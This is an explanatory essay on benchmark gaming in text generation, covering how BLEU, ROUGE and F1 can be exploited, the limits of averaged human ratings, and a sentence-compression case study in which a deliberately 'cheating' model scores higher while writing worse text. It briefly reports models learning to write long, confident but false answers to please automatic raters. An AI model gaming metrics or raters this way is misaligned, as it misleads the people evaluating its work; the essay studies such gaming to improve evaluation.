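# Can Manual Inspection of Model Outputs Reveal Benchmark Gaming That Standard Human Evaluation Misses?

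## How generated text is scored, and what counts as gaming a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems (*Benchmarking is Broken*, 2025, defines it similarly). Benchmark gaming is a gain in score that comes from fitting the scoring rule, the data or the raters instead of doing the task better. When the task is to write text, such as a translation or a summary, a scoring rule only roughly approximates a reader's judgment, so researchers have long asked people to judge outputs as a safeguard. But many of these human evaluations collect only one number per output, from a hurried or untrained rater. Manual inspection means reading individual outputs closely to find out what is wrong with each. Evidence on whether this finds gaming that standard human evaluation misses comes from fields as different as sentence compression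 and AI agents.

### References and automatic metrics

Most text benchmarks pair each input with a reference, an answer usually written by a person, against which outputs are compared. An automatic metric is a formula or model that scores an output without a human reader. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that almost all the common metrics measure how similar an output is to one or more references.

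*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) uses a dataset of restaurant descriptions in its experiments. In one example from that dataset, the input gives a name, an area, the type "restaurant" and the price range "moderate", and the reference is "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X", where X replaces the proper names. Suppose one system writes "X is a restaurant in X". All six of its words occur in the reference, so its precision, the share of output words that match, is 6/6. Its recall, the share of reference words that the output recovers, is 6/8. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), is about 0.86. If a second system writes "X is a highly priced restaurant in X", seven of its eight words match seven of the eight in the reference, so its F1 is 0.875. The second system scores higher even though it gets the price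 wrong and the first only omits it.

BLEU, the best-known metric for machine translation, is a more elaborate version of the same count. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (*BLEU*, 2002) designed it because human judging could take weeks or months, while developers were changing their systems every day. BLEU calculates the precision of single words and of runs of two, three and four words (n-grams), takes the geometric mean of the four figures, and applies a penalty if the output is too short. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, also counts overlapping n-grams. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated a text generator. About 94% used automatic metrics, and BLEU and ROUGE were by far the most common. For roughly three quarters of the metrics, the researchers didn't explain why they chose them.

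### Human evaluation as a check

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) calculated how loosely word overlap constrains a translation. BLEU ignores the order in which matching n-grams appear, so cutting a translation wherever two neighbouring words fail to form a matching pair and shuffling the pieces will not lower its score. A translation of k words with b matching pairs has at least (k − b)! such orderings. Their example, an 18-token sentence about a man boarding a plane to Miami, has 10 matching pairs and therefore at least 8!, or 40,320, orderings, few of them readable.

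BLEU can also misrank real competition entries. In a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. Callison-Burch and his co-authors found that BLEU scores correlated poorly with the judges' marks for meaning across seven entries (R² = 0.14), but strongly when they excluded the edited entry (R² = 0.87). The other six were all systems of one type, and developers had tuned most of them on BLEU. Automatic scores are even less reliable for single sentences. Novikova and colleagues tested 21 metrics and found that none correlated even moderately with human ratings of individual outputs.

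Researchers therefore kept using human raters, and the method has changed little. They sample outputs, have several people score each one on one or more criteria, and average the scores. Papineni and colleagues did this to test BLEU, using a random set of Chinese sentences with five English translations each. Twenty people, none of them a professional translator, scored every translation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The NIST judges used two five-point scales, one for fluency and one for adequacy, which is how much of the reference's meaning the translation expresses. Later evaluations often relied on crowd workers, who are recruited online and usually have no training in the task. Novikova and colleagues had three crowd workers score each output from 1 to 6 on three criteria.

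This is rating-scale evaluation, which is now one format among several. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 recent papers on longer generated texts. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of them, choices between two outputs in 22%, and the two main sorts of rating scale in 22% and 21%. The median evaluation covered 170 outputs with three raters. Researchers learn even less about an output from a yes-or-no judgement or a preference than from a mark out of five, so the newer formats do not help them identify what went wrong.

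Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which independent readers give the same verdict on the same output. Researchers usually report it as a coefficient, such as the 0.45 that Novikova and colleagues describe as moderate. Low agreement can come from vague instructions or from real differences of taste. High agreement shows that a verdict is repeatable, but not that it is right, since readers can all overlook the same thing. In the sample of Mei and colleagues, only about half of the papers with more than one rater reported agreement.

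Human evaluation is also becoming less common relative to the alternatives. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the share with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. In 2025 more papers (46%) used an AI judge, a language model that scores the outputs of other models, and only 16% of that year's papers compared an AI judge's verdicts with people's. When researchers do use human evaluation, they often limit it to systems that have already scored well on automatic metrics. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 61 practitioners, and 47% of those who ran crowd evaluations said they always or often applied this filter. A system that games the metric passes it easily, while a better system with a lower score may never reach a human reader.

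### Three kinds of gaming

Writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, Hamin and Edelman define cheating on an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it. For generated text, the gap can be in the test data, the metric's formula or the raters.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of benchmark criticism, gives a clear medical example of a model fitting flawed test data, drawn from work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. An image classifier identified collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to find the drain. That is of little use for diagnosis, because a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed. When the researchers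 removed the images with drains from the training data, performance dropped by over 20%.

Text benchmarks have their own loopholes. Gehrmann and colleagues report that in XSum, a popular dataset of news summaries, over 70% of the references contain information absent from the article. A system that invents details in the same style can therefore match the references better than one that keeps to its source. Leaked test items are another loophole. The same review of benchmark criticism describes a test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems from the website Codeforces if they dated from before 5 September 2021, but solved none from after that date.

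A system can exploit a metric's formula even when the data has no faults. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", its plain precision is 7/7, since every word in it occurs in the reference. BLEU counts each word at most as many times as it occurs in a single reference, which lowers the precision to 2/7. The two-word output "of the" can still get full precision, so BLEU also applies a length penalty, e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the output and r that of the closest reference. For a two-word output and a sixteen-word reference, the penalty is e^(−7), or about 0.0009. BLEU's inventors anticipated these exploits, but summarisation researchers found one in ROUGE much later. Gehrmann and colleagues note that, up to a certain length, longer summaries score higher even when they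 are worse. The danger grows when developers train a system on the metric itself, as they did with one of the three systems that Novikova and colleagues tested, because training then does nothing to discourage faults that the formula ignores.

A system can raise its scores by pleasing the raters because human judgement has regularities too. Studies collected by Gehrmann and colleagues found that crowd workers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content, that their marks for a summary's overall quality follow its language much more closely than experts' marks do, and that ratings of how informative a summary is vary with its length. A system can gain on all of these ratings by writing smoothly and at the right length, whatever it says. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same effect in models that learn from automatic stand-ins for human approval. These models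 may learn to write long, confident answers that score well but are false. When a system has fitted its raters' preferences, collecting more ratings of the same sort will mostly confirm the inflated score.

Benchmark gaming doesn't require intent. A developer who tries forty versions of a system and keeps the one with the best score has selected partly for quirks of the test set, even without looking at any test items. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* calls this adaptive overfitting. Training data from the web can also include a benchmark's answers by accident. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) treats such leaks, together with selective reporting and tuning toward raters' preferences, as instances of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A score is equally misleading whether or not anyone meant to game the benchmark, so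 intent matters mainly for assigning blame.

### Where manual inspection differs

In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they always or often examined generated texts by hand, but only 38% of those regularly followed a formal method. One interviewee described reading a lot of samples and picking the system that seemed better overall. Such informal reading may well catch gaming, but it leaves no record that an outsider could check. A documented inspection can differ from standard human evaluation in who reads, what they record, which outputs they read, and how much time and context they have.

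An expert reader is someone with professional or research knowledge of the task. Expertise matters more for some questions than for others. One study in the survey by Gehrmann and colleagues found that crowd workers had great difficulty judging whether German summaries were useful or repetitive, though they could judge other aspects of quality. Another ran the same crowd evaluation on different days of the week and got different results. Ordinary evaluations also use experts. Of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample that described their raters at all, half reported recruiting domain experts. But a researcher learns little more from an expert's score of 4 out of 5 than from a crowd worker's.

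*Natural Language Generation* (2025) contrasts the common five-point rating with error analysis, in which researchers identify and categorise the places where a text went wrong. In error annotation, the systematic version of this, the reader marks each fault and records its type and often its severity. An average rating can hide serious faults. If 95 out of 100 summaries earn a 5, and the other five invent a fact and earn a 1, the average is 4.8. Novikova and colleagues warn that averages fail to identify worst cases, and in their own data low ratings made up no more than 7% of the total. A rating also does not distinguish between kinds of fault. An output that leaves out words or content the reader needs (over-deletion) might get a 3, as might one that is grammatical but uninformative because it conveys little of the source. Gaming tends to produce the same fault in many outputs, and a list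 of faults by type shows this repetition, which ratings alone do not reveal.

Standard evaluations mostly use a random sample of outputs, which lets researchers estimate how common a problem is. An inspector may instead choose cases where faults are likely, such as inputs on which two systems differ. This will uncover more faults per hour, but the count no longer describes the system as a whole. Selection can also distort comparisons between evaluation methods. Gehrmann and colleagues cite evidence that choosing outputs on which models differ can exaggerate the agreement between human judgements and automatic metrics.

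The most obvious difference is time. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a 2021 exercise on checking the accuracy of generated texts, in which an annotator needed 20 to 30 minutes for a 300-word text, at about US$30 a text. Agreement was high, and the annotators caught categories of error that the automatic metrics could not detect. Another difference is context, which means whatever the reader can consult besides the output, such as the source text, the surrounding document or, for an AI agent, the transcript, a step-by-step record of what it wrote and did. The judges in the 2005 NIST evaluation never consulted the Arabic originals. Papineni and colleagues used one group of judges who knew only English, and who marked readability and fluency, and another group of native Chinese speakers, who could read the source. The English speakers rated one of the two human translators clearly above the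 other, while the Chinese speakers' marks showed no significant difference.

Those two groups differed both in what they could read and in who they were, so the comparison does not show which difference changed the verdict. Most of the evidence on manual inspection has this problem. Researchers who replace crowd workers with professionals often also give them the full document and ask them to label errors by type, while others read a handful of outputs chosen because the scores looked odd. The cases combine the four differences in different ways, so a success in any one case does not show which difference was responsible.

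## Sentence compression: what the human ratings reported, 2013 to 2020

Sentence compression means shortening a sentence while keeping it grammatical and preserving its important content. Most systems only delete words. They label each word 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and the kept words, in their original order, form the compression. A reader can check such an output against its source in a few seconds, which makes the task convenient for comparing scores, ratings and close reading.

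### A dataset built from headlines

A system that learns to delete words needs many examples of sentences paired with good compressions. In 2013 the commonly used collections held one to three thousand pairs. Filippova and Altun (2013), in *Overcoming the Lack of Parallel Data in Sentence Compression*, described a way to build a far larger collection without human writers. They collected English news articles and paired each headline with the first sentence of its article, since the two usually report the same event. Headlines seldom work as compressions because they leave out auxiliary verbs and words like "the", so Filippova and Altun used them as a guide to which parts of the sentence matter.

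Their program first discarded unsuitable pairs, such as those whose headline was a question, had no verb, or contained a noun, verb, adjective or adverb that wasn't in the sentence. It then parsed the sentence into a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, and marked the words that matched the headline. The smallest part of the tree that connected all the marked words became the reference. For example, the headline "British soldier killed in Afghanistan" led to the reference "A British soldier was killed in a blast in Afghanistan". The program had to keep "in a blast", which isn't in the headline, because it connects "was killed" to "in Afghanistan" in the tree.

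The result became known as the Google dataset. The public version has 200,000 training pairs and 10,000 evaluation pairs, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Google Sentence Compression*. Researchers usually test on the first 1,000 evaluation pairs. *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that sentences in this test set average 27 words and references average 11. A program produced all of these references, and Filippova and Altun had people rate only a small sample.

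### Scoring a compression

The main score on this dataset is F1 over kept words. If a system keeps k words, the reference keeps r, and m words belong to both, then

F1 = 2m / (k + r).

Researchers usually report the compression ratio as well:

compression ratio = length of the compression / length of the original sentence.

Some of them measure length in words and others in characters. A lower ratio means a shorter output.

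An example from the dataset discussed in *Evaluation Discrepancy Discovery* (Puzikov, 2021) shows how much the use of a single reference matters. The source sentence has 29 words. Its subordinate clause is about an athlete named Dickinson competing in the triple jump in Berlin in 1936, and its main clause is about two bronze medals at the Empire Games two years later. The reference keeps the subordinate clause in ten words, a compression ratio of 0.34: "Dickinson competed in triple jump at the 1936 Berlin Games".

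A compression could just as well keep the medals. Puzikov's 17-word alternative begins "Dickinson was a bronze medalist in the long jump and triple jump" and ends with the place and year. When words are matched by their position in the source sentence, the two compressions share only "Dickinson", so F1 is 2 × 1 / (17 + 10), or about 0.07. Both also contain "triple" and "jump", but from different places in the source. A looser count, matching words by spelling alone, would give seven shared words and an F1 of 0.52.

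If a system stops two words early and writes "Dickinson competed in triple jump at the 1936", all eight words are in the reference, so F1 is 2 × 8 / (8 + 10), or about 0.89. Even a system that deleted nothing would get 2 × 10 / (29 + 10), or about 0.51, far more than the grammatical alternative gets when words count by position.

Bad luck of this sort affects every system alike, and so evens out over 1,000 sentences, as long as no system is better than the others at guessing which of several good compressions the reference contains. But systems trained on 200,000 pairs can learn patterns specific to the dataset. Picking what a headline writer would pick is arguably part of the task. F1 also rises when a system reproduces the typical length of the references or the quirks of the program that extracted them, which is not part of the task.

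Researchers knew about these weaknesses before the dataset existed. Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2011) pointed out in *Evaluating sentence compression* that F1 gives every deletion equal weight, although dropping a negation can reverse a sentence's meaning and dropping an article hardly matters. They also objected to the assumption that each sentence has a single best compression. Handler, Dillon and O'Connor (2019) made the same objection to the Google dataset in *Human acceptability judgements for extractive sentence compression*. A journalist who wants shorter quotations from politicians and a commuter who wants to read film reviews on a phone need different compressions, but the dataset stores only one for each sentence.

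### The rating studies of 2015 and 2020

*Sentence Compression by Deletion with LSTMs* (Filippova, Alfonseca and colleagues, 2015) based its conclusions on human ratings and reported F1 only for completeness. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time and retains information from earlier words. The basic version of the system received only the words as input. The most elaborate version also received each word's parent in the dependency tree and information on whether the system had already kept or dropped that parent. Three raters scored compressions of 200 test sentences on five-point scales for readability (grammar, comprehensibility and fluency) and informativeness (how much important content was preserved).

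The plain LSTM had an F1 of 0.80 and average ratings of 4.51 for readability and 3.78 for informativeness. The syntax-aware version had a higher F1, 0.82, but a lower readability rating, 4.37, and nearly the same informativeness rating, 3.79. The baseline, an older system, had an F1 of 0.75 and ratings of 4.31 for readability and 3.55 for informativeness.

Filippova and her co-authors thought readability dropped because the syntax-aware version had learned to imitate the particular tree-pruning method used to make the references. Raters, unlike F1, did not penalise readable alternatives to those references. This is a diagnosis of benchmark gaming, and average ratings were enough to suggest it. The evidence was thin, though. The F1 differences among the LSTM versions were not significant, and the researchers tested the ratings only against the baseline, so the 0.14 gap in readability may be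 due to chance.

Researchers kept pursuing higher F1 scores despite the suggestion. *Higher-Order Syntactic Attention Network* (2018) used syntax in another way and reached an F1 of 83.2 on a 100-point scale. It also reported better readability and informativeness than its baselines. Kamigaito and Okumura (2020) reached 85.5 in *Syntactically Look-Ahead Attention Network for Sentence Compression*. *From Lengthy to Lucid* (2023), a survey of the field, infers from a table of such scores that syntactic and linguistic features improve neural models on the Google dataset. A table of F1 scores cannot show that the 2015 raters found no benefit from syntax.

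Kamigaito and Okumura's human evaluation was more careful than the earlier ones in several ways. They removed sentences that all the models had compressed identically, took the first 100 that remained, and recruited twelve raters. To limit the effect of unusually strict or lenient raters, they dropped the two with the highest and lowest averages and reported the scores of the other ten. The raters saw output from only the five models with the best ROUGE-L scores. Readability ranged from 3.82 to 3.94 across these models, and informativeness from 3.77 to 3.90. The new model had the best informativeness and the second-best readability.

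### What the averages left out

An average rating limits how many outputs can be very bad. If the average on a five-point scale is a, at most (5 − a)/4 of the outputs can be rated 1, so an average of 4.5 is possible even when one output in ten is rated 1. The limit is 12% for the plain LSTM's readability and 30% for its informativeness.

These are limits, not estimates. Filippova and colleagues report that only a few of the plain LSTM's 200 outputs averaged 2 or 3 for readability, which rules out the worst case for readability. They give no similar count for informativeness. They also left out about 1% of outputs because the three raters had scored them 1, 3 and 5, meaning that one rater saw a complete failure and another saw none.

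Kamigaito and Okumura published a little more of the distribution by giving the share of ratings that were 4 or higher. Their best model, which had the highest F1 on the dataset at the time, received such ratings about 75% of the time for readability and 78% for informativeness. The remaining ratings, about 25% and 22%, were 3 or lower.

The 2015 paper gives no such shares, but it includes some of its system's failures. One output is "Gwyneth Paltrow are to separate", from a sentence about Paltrow and her husband Chris Martin. Another is "Another woman trooper prevented two women commuters", from a report that a trooper had stopped two women from ending their lives. The second looks grammatical, so a rater who focuses mainly on fluency could rate it highly, but it omits what the trooper stopped the women from doing, which is the main point of the original sentence.

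Filippova and her co-authors traced such over-deletion to the training data. Even when a sentence contained little that could safely be removed, the system deleted more than half of it to match the compression ratio in its training data. Puzikov notes that most published systems have ratios between 0.38 and 0.43, which suggests that the ratio reflects the dataset more than any particular system. A system that over-deletes in this way has a normal compression ratio and scores well on F1 whenever the reference is equally short. Filippova's team found the pattern by reading outputs, but they presented it through examples and didn't count how many of the 200 outputs had the fault, so their reading could not change the ranking of the systems.

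### When the references are rated no better than the systems

In three of the studies, people rated the references, or text made by the same extraction rules, alongside other compressions. The table gives average readability, then average informativeness. *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor, Alberti and colleagues, 2016) used a scale from 0 to 5, and the other two studies used five-point scales.

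| Study | Sentences | Automatic references | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filippova and Altun | 50 | 4.26 / 3.70 | Original headlines: 4.36 / 3.86 |
| Filippova and Alfonseca (2015), in *Fast k-best Sentence Compression* | 100 | 4.33 / 3.84 | Their own system: 4.41 / 3.91 |
| Andor and colleagues | 200 | 4.31 / 3.77 | Their best system: 4.67 / 4.07 |

Filippova and Altun found no significant difference between their references and journalists' headlines, and concluded that the dataset was of high quality. A sample of 50 can't support much confidence in that conclusion. The standard deviations for readability were 1.01 for the references and 0.75 for the headlines. With sentences as the units, a gap between two such averages would need to exceed roughly a third of a point to be significant in an ordinary comparison. The larger spread is also a concern because it means the references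 were less even in quality than the headlines. The paper's appendix includes the reference "Three men were arrested are in connection to a bank robbery". The program had joined words from two different clauses because the headline mentioned both the arrests and the robbery.

A system can get a perfect score on that item only by copying the error. The grammatical output "Three men were arrested" keeps four of the reference's eleven words and adds no others, so its F1 is 8/15, or 0.53.

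Filippova and Alfonseca collected three ratings for each item and described their system's output as indistinguishable from the references. They measured agreement between raters with the intra-class correlation, which approaches 1 when the variation in ratings comes almost entirely from the outputs rather than the raters. It was 0.59 for readability and 0.51 for informativeness, which they called fair reliability. Andor and his co-authors went further and found that every system in their human evaluation scored significantly better than the automatic extractions.

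These results may mean that the systems were very good. A model trained on two million noisy examples can learn the regular patterns and ignore random errors, so its output may well be cleaner than its training data. The results may also mean that the references were poor, in which case matching them is no great achievement. Both could be true, and Puzikov later found that many of the references were faulty.

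The ratings undermine F1 as a target. A system with an F1 of 1 would reproduce the references word for word and so receive the same ratings. In the study by Andor and colleagues, the references received 4.31 and 3.77, while a system with an F1 of only 0.81 received 4.67 and 4.07. If the ratings are right, compressions must get worse at some point as F1 rises from 0.81 to 1. The researchers had these numbers in 2016 but presented the comparison as a success for their systems.

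### Length, raters and what could be compared

Human ratings have biases, and Napoles and colleagues measured some of them before the Google dataset appeared. They had a system compress each of 250 sentences to different lengths and asked people to rate the results. Ratings for both meaning and grammar fell steadily as the outputs got shorter. To check that the system was not causing the drop, they compressed another 50 sentences by hand to many different lengths. Ratings of these fell too, most steeply once less than 40% of the words remained. A difference of five percentage points in compression ratio could change a rating by as much as 0.1.

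A difference in how many words two systems keep can reverse a comparison between them. One published study rated Clarke and Lapata's system above McDonald's, but Clarke and Lapata's outputs kept 78% of the words and McDonald's only 69%. When Napoles and her co-authors set both systems to keep about 64% and collected new ratings, McDonald's came out slightly ahead, although the difference was not significant.

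Length does not explain the results on the Google dataset as easily. The four systems in the 2015 LSTM study had nearly equal compression ratios. Filippova and Alfonseca's system matched the references' ratings even though its outputs were slightly shorter, keeping 38% of the sentence against a test set average of 40.5%. Kamigaito and Okumura's best model produced slightly longer outputs than its rivals. It kept about 1.4 percentage points more than their base model, which by the 2011 estimate would explain some 0.03 of its 0.10 lead in informativeness. The effect could be larger here, since compressions on this dataset keep around 40% of the words, near the point where ratings of the hand-made compressions began to fall quickly.

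Napoles and colleagues also found that people rated grammar about 0.3 points higher when they saw a compression without its source. Raters in the Google studies of 2013 and 2015 saw the source, so this effect cannot have inflated their ratings. Differences between groups of raters are harder to dismiss, because two groups that rated the output of the same McDonald model gave average scores 0.5 to 0.7 points apart, several times the gap between any two neural systems in the studies above. Even raters with linguistic training would still differ somewhat, because well-formedness is a matter of degree. Handler and colleagues screened out careless crowd workers and asked the rest only whether a shortened sentence sounded acceptable, but agreement was just 0.29 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

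Within one study the same raters judge all the systems, so a strict or lenient group has little effect on the ranking. Ratings from different years are harder to compare. Between 2015 and 2020 the best F1 in these papers rose from 0.82 to 0.855, while average readability fell from about 4.4 or 4.5 to 3.9. This could be because the later raters were stricter, or because Kamigaito and Okumura removed sentences on which all the models agreed, which were probably the easy ones. The 2020 raters did not judge any 2015 system, so the ratings don't show whether compressions had improved along with F1.

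## Sentence compression: a system that scored higher and wrote worse

In 2021 Puzikov built two compression systems and read their outputs for the same 200 sentences. One was an ordinary model with a slightly higher F1 than any earlier system in the comparison. The other was a contrived model that scored even higher because it received part of the correct answer while it worked. Its text was much worse, with only 44 of its 200 outputs grammatical, compared with 146 for the ordinary model. Puzikov also read the references for these sentences and found fewer than a third of them acceptable.

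### The ordinary model and the contrived one

Both models use BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of text. BERT converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. In the ordinary model, one extra layer turns each vector into a score between 0 and 1, and the model keeps the words that score at least 0.5. It labels each word without using its decisions about the others.

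Over ten training runs, the ordinary model averaged an F1 of 0.857 on the 1,000 test sentences. It averaged 0.860 on the development set, the other 9,000 evaluation pairs, which developers can consult while they improve a system. Kamigaito and Okumura's far more elaborate system scored 0.855 on the test set. The ordinary model's scores varied by about 0.002 from run to run, so the two systems scored about the same.

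Puzikov then tried to make the output more grammatical by adding a memory. Along with each word's vector, the model received the vectors of the last one or two words kept. During training, these were the words kept in the reference. At test time they were the words the model itself had kept, so one bad decision could affect the next. For two of the four versions, Puzikov mixed the model's own decisions into training to prepare it for its mistakes. None of the four beat the ordinary model, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.840 to 0.849.

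The contrived model is the version with a one-word memory, except that its memory holds the reference's words during testing as well as training. Its F1 was 0.901, compared with 0.849 for the same design using its own decisions. Puzikov calls it a "cheating" model and ran it only once. It can't be used in practice, because sentences outside the benchmark have no reference. The two models kept almost the same share of the words on average (0.418 and 0.423), so the higher score doesn't come from a change in length.

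### How F1 can rise while the text falls apart

The memory also reveals whether the reference keeps the previous word, because the last word kept so far is either that word or an earlier one. The model therefore gets the correct label for each word one step late. This raises F1 a lot, because references consist mostly of runs of consecutive words.

Suppose a program ignores the text and keeps only the words that come right after a word kept in the reference. The reference for the sentence about the athlete Dickinson is "Dickinson competed in triple jump at the 1936 Berlin Games", and the source has "who" after "Dickinson" and "was" after "Games". The program's output would be "who in triple jump at the 1936 Berlin Games was". Eight of its ten words are also in the ten-word reference, so its F1 is 0.80, as high as the plain LSTM's in 2015.

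The same calculation works for any reference. Let the reference have r words in g separate runs, each followed by a word that the reference deletes. The program misses the first word of each run and adds the word after it, so it keeps r words, of which r − g are correct:

F1 = 2(r − g) / (r + r) = 1 − g/r.

With ten words in two runs, this gives an F1 of 0.80. All the errors fall at the joins between runs, where a compression most easily becomes ungrammatical, but F1 gives them no extra weight. Leaving out a word inside a run also lowers F1 only slightly. "A British was killed in a blast in Afghanistan" lacks one of the ten words in its reference, so its F1 is 18/19, or 0.95.

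The contrived model does not follow this crude rule, and it does not always exploit the leak. For the Dickinson sentence, it produced only "Dickinson was a", which has an F1 of 0.15. The effect of the late answers is easy to see in other outputs. The table shows three sentences for which Puzikov prints the reference and both outputs. F1 is calculated by matching words by position in the source, with the possessive "'s" counted as a word.

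| Reference | Ordinary model | F1 | Contrived model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanico has become Provisur's global partner in commercial freezing technology | Provisur Technologies has entered into an agreement with Scanico | 0 | Provisur has become Provisur's partner in commercial freezing technology | 0.86 |
| she may be suffering from hypothermia after battling in a Sport Relief challenge | Davina McCall has undergone medical tests | 0 | Davina McCall has undergone tests be suffering from hypothermia | 0.36 |
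| Who joins for the remainder of the season subject | Watford have announced the signing of Lucas Neill | 0 | Watford announced the signing Lucas season | 0.13 |

The Provisur sentence has two clauses, the first reporting an agreement between two companies and the second explaining what it is. The ordinary model kept the first clause but the reference keeps the second, so a good compression scores 0. The contrived model kept "Provisur" from the first clause, then deleted "Scanico" at the start of the second. The reference keeps "Scanico", so the model's memory still held that word at the next step, and from there the model reproduced the rest of the second clause except "global". In the resulting sentence Provisur becomes its own partner, yet F1 is 0.86 (assuming "has" comes from the second clause). If the model's memory had held its own decisions, the last kept word would have been "Provisur",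 and the model could have continued from there.

The same thing happens in the output about the television presenter Davina McCall. The model starts with the medical tests and then switches mid-sentence to the clause that the reference keeps.

### What the reading found

To find the ordinary model's weak spots, Puzikov chose the 200 development sentences on which it had its lowest F1, whereas earlier evaluations typically used the first 200 test sentences. Each output got separate verdicts on grammaticality and informativeness, and Puzikov sorted the faults into types. "Readability" was not a criterion, because it covers several qualities and a rater can't easily tell which to mark.

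| | Ordinary model | Contrived model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the whole development set | 0.860 | 0.901 |
| Grammatical outputs, of 200 | 146 (73%) | 44 (22%) |
| Informative outputs, of 200 | 105 (52.5%) | 41 (20.5%) |

The ordinary model compressed 146 of the 200 sentences grammatically. The contrived model compressed 115 of those ungrammatically, and fixed the grammar in 13 of the other 54. Informativeness got worse in 78 sentences and better in 15. The informativeness counts are off by one, since they give a net loss of 63 and the totals fell by 64, but the difference doesn't affect the result.

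Although the sample was drawn from the ordinary model's lowest-scoring outputs, Puzikov reports that many were grammatical and informative and scored badly only because they differed from the reference. Some were better than the reference. For one football report, the reference is "We saw their two and raised to three", while the model's output names the two teams and gives the result.

Seven types of fault account for the rest.

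| Fault | What is wrong | Example | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitched clauses | Parts of different clauses run together without the words that linked them | Buyers should beware are being sold on Craigslist | Contrived model |
| Abrupt ending | The text stops before the sentence is complete | The South Sydney star had no case to | Ordinary model |
| Missing verb | A verb that the grammar requires is gone | People giant waves crash against the railway line and buildings at Dawlish | Ordinary model |
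| Stranded opening | The text begins with a word such as "which" or "that" and has no main clause | Which failed to stop | Reference |
| Missing information | The text lacks context that a reader needs in order to understand it | Mount Hope became the third largest city | Ordinary model |
| Unresolved pronoun | The text begins with "he", "she" or "it" and never names the subject | She hopes her album Britney Jean will inspire people | Ordinary model |
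| Changed meaning | The text contradicts or distorts the source | Saskia frustrates people | Contrived model |

Stitching was the most common grammatical fault in both systems. In the contrived model, it accounted for around 80% of these faults, or roughly 125 of the 156 ungrammatical outputs. The ordinary model's other common fault was ending abruptly, and only one of its outputs lacked a necessary verb. More than 80% of the contrived model's informativeness failures came from missing information, or over-deletion.

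A reader can see most of these faults without the source, but changed meaning is an exception. "Saskia frustrates people" is fluent and complete, but in the original, Saskia Edwards is a radio intern who asked people in Brisbane what frustrates them about others. In another of the contrived model's outputs, the rapper Professor Green is "arrested on suspicion of report a robbery". He had reported a robbery, and the police arrested him on suspicion of drink driving. Here the reader can at least tell from the bad grammar that something is missing.

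### The audit of the references

To understand the low scores, Puzikov had to compare the outputs with the references, and noticed that many references were defective. A check of all 200 references found that only 63 (31.5%) were both grammatical and informative. The others included "Starbucks has said guns are", from a report that the company no longer welcomed guns in its US cafes, and "Akkineni Nageswara Rao was one", about a star of Indian cinema.

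How Filippova and Altun built the dataset explains several of these faults. When their program matched a headline to its sentence, it counted a pronoun as a match for the name it stands for. In their example, "Barack Obama said he will attend G20", if the headline mentions Obama once, the reference may contain either the name or "he", but not both. Since "he" is the subject of "will attend" and the name belongs to "said", the smallest part of the tree that covers the headline would give "he will attend G20". The McCall reference in the table above, which begins with "she", fits this pattern.

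Stitched references probably come from another shortcut. Filippova and Altun added an artificial root to each tree and connected it to every inflected verb, so that a compression could consist of any clause in the sentence. As a side effect, the program could join two clauses through the root without keeping any of the words between them. This would explain "Three men were arrested are in connection to a bank robbery", the reference in their appendix. The program could also extract a relative clause on its own, which is how a reference can be just "Which failed to stop".

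A model trained on such references will learn to start sentences with unexplained pronouns. Puzikov attributes the ordinary model's pronoun faults mainly to this and expects cleaning the data would improve the outputs.

### How far the conclusions hold

The figure of 31.5% is weak evidence about the dataset as a whole. Puzikov picked the sentences on which the ordinary model and the reference disagreed most, and a strange reference is one of the main reasons for such disagreement, so faulty references are probably over-represented. The 200 sentences make up 2.2% of the development set, and the 137 with faulty references make up 1.5%. The true share of faulty references could be close to 1.5% or far higher. Other evidence suggests that many references are reasonable. Handler and colleagues report that good models reproduce more than 30% of the references word for word, which would be hard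 if most of them were random fragments. The 50 references that raters judged favourably for Filippova and Altun were also a random sample. Estimating the true share would require checking randomly chosen references against the same list of faults.

The selection also affects the comparison between the two models. Puzikov argues that it can only favour the contrived model, since these were the ordinary model's worst cases. That is right for F1, but for grammar the bias may well go the other way. On these sentences the ordinary model chose a different part of the source from the one in the reference. The contrived model was trained on the same data and would probably have made similar choices, so its memory repeatedly conflicted with what it had just written. This conflict produced the sentence in which Provisur partners with itself. The supplied answers do no harm where a model would have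 chosen the reference's words anyway, so the damage across all 9,000 sentences was probably smaller than in these 200. The contrived model may even have written better text on some of the other sentences.

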